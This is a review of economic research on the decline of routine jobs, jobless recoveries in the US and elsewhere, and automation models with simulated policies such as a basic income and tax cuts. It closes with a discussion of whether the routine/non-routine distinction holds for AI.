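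Gaggl and Kaufmann's work is good support for how Jaimovich and Siu sort jobs, but weaker support for their explanation. It covers the same country and the same recessions, and a break around 1990 could have several causes. For example, firms can move routine work abroad, and US employment data alone do not distinguish this from automation.

### Evidence from other countries

If technology causes jobless recoveries, they should also occur in other rich countries, where middle-wage jobs have declined too. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) looked for jobless recoveries after 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011 in 17 countries, including the United States. They found that GDP recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but hours worked did not recover significantly more slowly.

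They then compared 28 industries within each country. In the United States, the results agreed with Jaimovich and Siu. Growth in hours during the first year of a recovery slowed after 1985, and it slowed by about 2 percentage points more in industries that were one standard deviation more routine-intensive. Across all 17 countries, the corresponding figure was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither industries with more exposure to robots nor middle-skill employment recovered more slowly than before. Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology is probably not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. They mention longer unemployment benefits and the decline of unions as other possible causes of the American ones.

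A weakness of their industry comparison is that they measured how routine each industry is from the jobs Americans did in 1980. By this measure, routine-intensive industries have had slower long-run employment growth since 1985 in the United States, but not elsewhere. Yet other researchers have found that routine occupations declined in Europe too. The measure may therefore miss much of the loss of routine jobs outside the United States, and with it any effect of that loss on recoveries. This weakness doesn't account for the finding that total hours recovered about as well as before.

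Jaimovich and Siu got a different result from Graetz and Michaels for total employment in 14 Western European countries. They divided the change in employment in the year after each recession by the number of jobs lost during it. On average, countries gained 1.44 jobs for every job lost before 1990, but after 1990 they lost another 0.73. The same measure for output hardly changed. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since Graetz and Michaels did not scale recoveries by the size of the loss. Scaling makes deep and shallow recessions comparable, but the ratio can become very large when few jobs were lost, so a few recessions can dominate the average.

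Jaimovich and Siu's European data do not include workers' occupations, so the data can show only that recoveries weakened at about the time polarization began. Jaimovich and Siu accept that the link outside the United States "deserves further study". The case that the loss of routine jobs accounts for jobless recoveries is strong for the United States, but it remains unproven elsewhere.

Even the American evidence comes from three recessions. After a fourth, in 2020, employment began to rise again within a few months, so recoveries in the era of polarization are not always jobless. But that recession is a poor guide to downturns that mainly hit routine jobs, because the pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and other services whose workers mostly count as non-routine.

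## Research on automation, policy and the bearing on AI

Jaimovich and Siu worked with the labor economist Guido Matias Cortes to study what people do if the routine jobs they would have held don't come back after recessions. Cortes had already tracked male heads of household from 1976 to 2007 and found that the most able routine workers were more likely than others to move up into non-routine cognitive jobs, while the least able were more likely to move down into non-routine manual ones.

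### Who stopped doing routine work

Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, used the same household survey as the work on jobless recoveries. Between 1979 and 2014, the share of Americans aged 20 to 64 with a routine job fell by 9.3 percentage points. Part of the fall came from the population becoming older and better educated, but 7.7 points came from people being less likely to hold a routine job than people of the same age, sex and education had been earlier.

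This change was concentrated among men under 50 with no more than a high school diploma in routine manual work, and among women under 50 with a high school diploma or some college in routine cognitive work. Among women in their twenties who had finished high school but not gone to college, the share in routine cognitive jobs fell by 9.9 points from 1989 to 2014. The share not working rose by 9.8 points, and the share in non-routine manual jobs rose by 7.1. The share in non-routine cognitive jobs, which would have been a move up, fell by 2.6 points.

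Cortes and colleagues attribute about 65% of the total decline in routine employment to the changed behavior of these groups when they hold the make-up of the population at its starting point. When they instead let the population change as it did and froze only the behavior of these groups, routine employment still fell by 5.4 points, so the groups account for about 42% of the decline. The groups' changed behavior explains more of the rise in the share of people without work. That share rose by 3.1 points from 1989 to 2014, and would have risen by only 0.2 points if these groups had behaved as before.

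In a companion study, *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) looked at how people enter and leave routine jobs. They matched individuals in the survey from one month to the next between 1976 and 2012 and calculated how often people moved between employment, unemployment and being out of the labor force (neither working nor looking for work). Then they reset some of these rates to their pre-polarization levels and recalculated routine employment.

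Three changes explain nearly two-thirds of the decline. Unemployed people became less likely to find a routine job, people outside the labor force became less likely to enter one, and routine workers became more likely to leave the labor force. The first change alone explains 17% of the decline up to 2007 and 37% up to the end of 2012. The behavior of young people mattered most. So the decline came largely from people not getting routine jobs, although people leaving them also mattered, especially before 2007. A policy aimed only at laid-off workers would miss many of those affected.

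### How much of this automation explains

Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu then asked whether automation alone could produce these changes. In their model, output depends on the sum A + L, where A is automation capital (computers, software and communications equipment) and L is routine labor. Because the two are added, machines can fully replace routine workers. The economists chose this assumption to make the effect of automation as large as possible.

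People first decide whether to work, and then find out their ability u in routine work. A routine job pays u × W_R and a manual job pays everyone W_M, so a person takes the routine job if

u ≥ W_M / W_R

More automation capital lowers W_R. Some people near the threshold switch to manual jobs, and others don't work at all because working now pays less on average. Both changes are in the same direction as in the data.

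The sizes of the changes are harder to match with the model. By 2014, the stock of automation capital was about 2.7 times what earlier trends implied. In the groups most affected, the employment rate fell from 72.7% to 64.9%, and the share of workers in manual jobs rose from 18.4% to 30.9%. With the most favorable values for how wages respond, the model produces about half of the shift into manual jobs but less than a third of the fall in employment. There is a trade-off because many people will move into manual jobs only if manual wages hold up as they arrive, and if wages hold up, few people have a reason to stop working. Cortes and colleagues concluded that automation on its own explains a relatively small part of the combined change, and named trade, outsourcing and policy among the other possible causes.

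### A second model, with winners and losers

Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten, Siu and Yedid-Levi returned to the question in *The Macroeconomics of Automation* (2020), using a larger model built to compare policies. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published the paper in 2021, but the results below are from the 2020 version.

To identify people who would have held routine jobs if nothing had changed, they first trained a machine-learning program on survey data from 1984 to 1989 to predict a person's occupation from age, education, sex and race. They then applied it to later years. The program sorted people into a "high-skill" type, likely to do non-routine cognitive work, and a "low-skill" type, likely to do something else. Education was the strongest predictor.

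Among low-skill men, the share in routine jobs fell from 67% in 1989 to 57% in 2017. The share outside the labor force rose from 17% to 24%, and the share in non-routine manual jobs from 11% to 15%. Unemployment hardly changed. Low-skill women show a similar pattern from 2001 on.

Men without a college degree in 2017 may differ from those in 1989, because more people now go to college. Jaimovich and colleagues therefore also compared young men with similarly low scores on a test of cognitive ability. Routine employment fell by about as much, but about half of the men who no longer held routine jobs did manual work and half left the labor force, instead of one-third and two-thirds. So the decline in routine employment seems well established, though the split between manual work and leaving the labor force seems less certain.

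In the model, output is

Y = K^γ × M^(η(1−γ)) × Q^((1−η)(1−γ))

where

Q = [(1−α)C^s + αT^s]^(1/s)

T = [A^ν + R^ν]^(1/ν)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings, M is non-routine manual labor, R is routine labor and C is non-routine cognitive labor. Automation capital, A, and R together produce T, the economy's routine work. T and C combine to give Q. The exponents γ, η and α set the weight of each input, while ν and s set how easily one input can replace another.

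With ν at 0.46, a 1% rise in the cost of routine labor relative to automation capital leads firms to change the ratio of the two by about 1.9%, so machines readily replace routine workers. With s at −1.1, the corresponding figure for cognitive labor and routine work is about 0.5%, so cheaper machines make cognitive workers more valuable.

Firms in this model choose how much automation capital to buy. Jaimovich and colleagues lowered its price by 68%, the drop they estimate for information and communication technology from 1989 to 2017. Output rose by 12%. They measured welfare as the percentage change in consumption that would affect people as much as the price drop did. People who stayed in routine jobs lost 6.5%, those who left the labor force lost 4%, and those who moved to manual jobs lost 1%. People already in manual jobs gained 5%, and high-skill workers gained 23%, partly because the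 model assumes that they own all the firms.

Jaimovich and colleagues say that cheaper automation accounts for about half of the decline in routine work, or 7.85% compared with 16% in the data. They describe both figures as percentage points in the text, but the actual fall was 10 points, or 16% measured in logarithms. "About half" is right only if 7.85 is also a percentage, which is how they report it in their table of results.

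The two papers measure different things, so this does not reverse the earlier finding. The 2016 model was meant to explain where people went. The 2020 model takes the split between manual work and leaving the labor force as an input, used to set ν and s, and is tested only on the size of the decline.

The decline in the 2016 model is fairly close in size to the actual one. The employment rates above imply that routine employment in the most affected groups fell by about 24%. In the simplest version of the model, where all workers are equally able, automation lowers it by about 9%. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation uses an approximation meant for small changes, which treats a near-tripling of automation capital as a doubling. Without the approximation, the same version gives a fall of about 16%, two-thirds of the actual one. Automation probably explains a substantial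 part of the loss of routine jobs, but neither model explains well why so many people ended up in manual work and so many others stopped working.

### What each policy would do

Jaimovich and colleagues simulated five policies in an economy already changed by automation. They raised unemployment benefits by about $420 a month, the amount that returns low-skill participation in the labor force to its 1989 level. The basic income, the payments to people outside the labor force and the tax cut are worth the same amount per recipient. A tax on high-skill workers' wages funds all of these.

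The first row of the table compares the economy after automation with the one before. The other rows compare each policy with the economy after automation. The last four columns show the change in welfare for people who stay in the same position.

| | Output | Share outside the labor force | Routine workers | Manual workers | Outside the labor force | High-skill workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
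| Automation | +12.0% | +2.2 points | −6.5% | +5.0% | 0 | +22.6% |
| Retraining | +1.0% | −2.2 points | +1.2% | −3.3% | 0 | +2.0% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | −0.1% | −2.2 points | +1.8% | +2.4% | 0 | +0.1% |
| Universal basic income | −10.4% | +5.8 points | +6.2% | +7.4% | +34.1% | −21.9% |
| Payments to people outside the labor force | −10.0% | +15.1 points | +3.5% | +3.2% | +34.7% | −23.0% |
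| No income tax for low-skill workers | +0.3% | −5.2 points | +10.1% | +10.8% | 0 | −5.0% |

Retraining raises the ability of people outside the labor force to do manual work. About a tenth of them take it up, and those who find manual work gain 9%. They also compete with people already in manual jobs, whose wages fall, and some of those people leave the labor force. The simulation leaves out the cost of training. Jaimovich and colleagues calculate that the program would pay for itself if it cost less per participant than about a third of GDP per head, but they doubt that anyone could run one on this scale.

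Higher unemployment benefits draw people into the labor force, because only those looking for work can receive them. They also strengthen workers' position in wage bargaining, so firms create fewer jobs and unemployment rises slightly. The effects of these two changes on total output nearly cancel out. Jaimovich and colleagues write that most low-skill workers recover about half of what they lost to automation, but by their own figures, people who stay in routine jobs recover only about a quarter.

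A universal basic income nearly makes up for routine workers' losses and greatly helps people outside the labor force. To pay for it, the tax rate on high-skill workers has to rise from about 27% to 62%. High-skill workers then work 14% less, which makes other workers less productive and lowers their wages. This cancels almost all of the output gained from automation. Payments to people outside the labor force reduce output by about as much, and they directly reward people for not working.

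Ending income tax for low-skill workers does best on most measures. It more than makes up for what routine workers lost, brings people into the labor force and leaves output about the same. High-skill workers keep most of their gains from automation. It does nothing for people who stay outside the labor force, but in the model all of them were already outside it before automation.

The 10% loss of output from a basic income depends heavily on who is taxed to fund it and how. In the model, a tax on profits does no economic damage because firms can deduct what they spend on investment and hiring. Jaimovich and colleagues nevertheless kept that tax fixed in their policy simulations and raised all the money by taxing high-skill wages. A different mix of taxes could make the loss much smaller, although real profit taxes do some damage and might not raise enough money. In the model, a tax on automation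 capital could also undo all the effects of automation, including the 12% gain in output.

### Public writing on automation

Jaimovich presented this research to general readers in *Disappearing middle class* (Jaimovich, 2020), a public paper for the UBS Center. He concluded that no "magic bullet" policy would make everyone better off, and that each policy creates winners and losers. This slightly overstates the simulation results, since higher unemployment benefits left none of the groups in the table worse off. He also wrote that automation was increasingly likely to reach occupations people had thought were immune. He left open whether jobs would vanish or people would specialize in what they do better than machines.

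*How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2017), written for the Brookings Institution, reviewed the wider evidence. Its cover is dated November 2017, but it cites work from 2019, so the text must be later. The American data on jobless recoveries had left open whether routine jobs disappeared because of machines or because firms moved them abroad. On this question, the review includes a comparison by Cortes and Diego Morris of occupations in the United States and Mexico. If firms had mainly moved routine jobs to Mexico, those jobs should have grown there, but the same occupations tended to shrink in both countries.

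A British tax break gives more direct evidence. From 2000 to 2004, only small firms could claim it for spending on information technology, so Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright could compare firms just above and just below the size limit. The spending raised employment and earnings among non-routine cognitive workers and lowered them among routine cognitive ones. Jaimovich and Siu knew of no study that had measured how much of the loss of routine jobs came from automation and how much from globalization.

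The two texts give different figures for the size of the decline, and the research papers give others, partly because the figures use different populations as the denominator.

| Source | Share in routine jobs | Measured among | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaimovich and Siu, Brookings | 56% to 40% | people with jobs | 1982–2017 |
| Jaimovich, Zurich | about half to one-third | people with jobs | mid-1980s to 2020 |
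| Cortes and colleagues, 2016 | 40.5% to 31.2% | everyone aged 20–64 | 1979–2014 |
| Cortes and colleagues, 2014 | 36.1% to 27.0% | everyone aged 16–75 | peak to end of 2012 |

The Brookings figures are better for the share of jobs because they come with exact years. The "one-third" in the Zurich paper is closer to the share of all adults than to the share of employed people.

The policy results also changed between versions of the automation model. In an earlier version, described in the Brookings review, a basic income had only small effects on labor force participation. In the 2020 version, a basic income raised the share of people outside the labor force by more than twice as much as automation did. A basic income is expensive in both versions, but its effect on participation is less certain.

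### Does the routine boundary hold for AI?

In the Brookings review, Jaimovich and Siu expected AI to have important effects on work, citing drivers, radiologists and pathologists. They stressed that machines automate tasks rather than whole jobs, so if a hospital robot delivers medicine, nurses may spend more time counseling patients. Jaimovich's work with Cortes and Siu on women in high-skill jobs gives some support to this view. From 1980 to 2000, the share of college-educated women in such jobs rose from 54% to 59%, while the share of college-educated men fell from 66% to 63%. The three researchers attribute much of women's growing share of these jobs to the rising importance of social skills.

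These remarks date from before language models came into wide use. Neither of Jaimovich's working papers listed on IDEAS for 2023 and 2024 has AI in its title.

The distinction between routine and non-routine work originally depended on whether programmers could write a task down as instructions. Machine learning weakens this distinction because a system can learn a task from examples without anyone spelling out the steps. Language models now write software, and software engineers are one of the review's examples of non-routine cognitive workers. The distinction has a firmer basis for manual work such as gardening or child care, where the difficulty is acting in uncontrolled surroundings.

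If AI replaces cognitive labor, automation capital in the 2020 model would have to substitute for C as well as R. The 23% gain for high-skill workers could then shrink or become a loss in wages, though they would still gain as owners of firms. Four of the five policies rely on taxing high-skill wages, which would be a poor source of revenue if those wages were falling. The ranking of policies therefore applies to the automation of routine work and may not apply to AI.

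In the worker-flows study, routine employment shrank largely because fewer people entered it, especially young people, so AI might first reduce hiring into cognitive jobs without causing many layoffs. But a fall in hiring of young graduates would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The Brookings review cites evidence that growth in demand for high-skill cognitive work had already slowed after 2000, while the supply of graduates kept rising. A convincing study would have to compare people with the same education and check that jobs exposed to AI were following the same trend as other jobs before the technology arrived.
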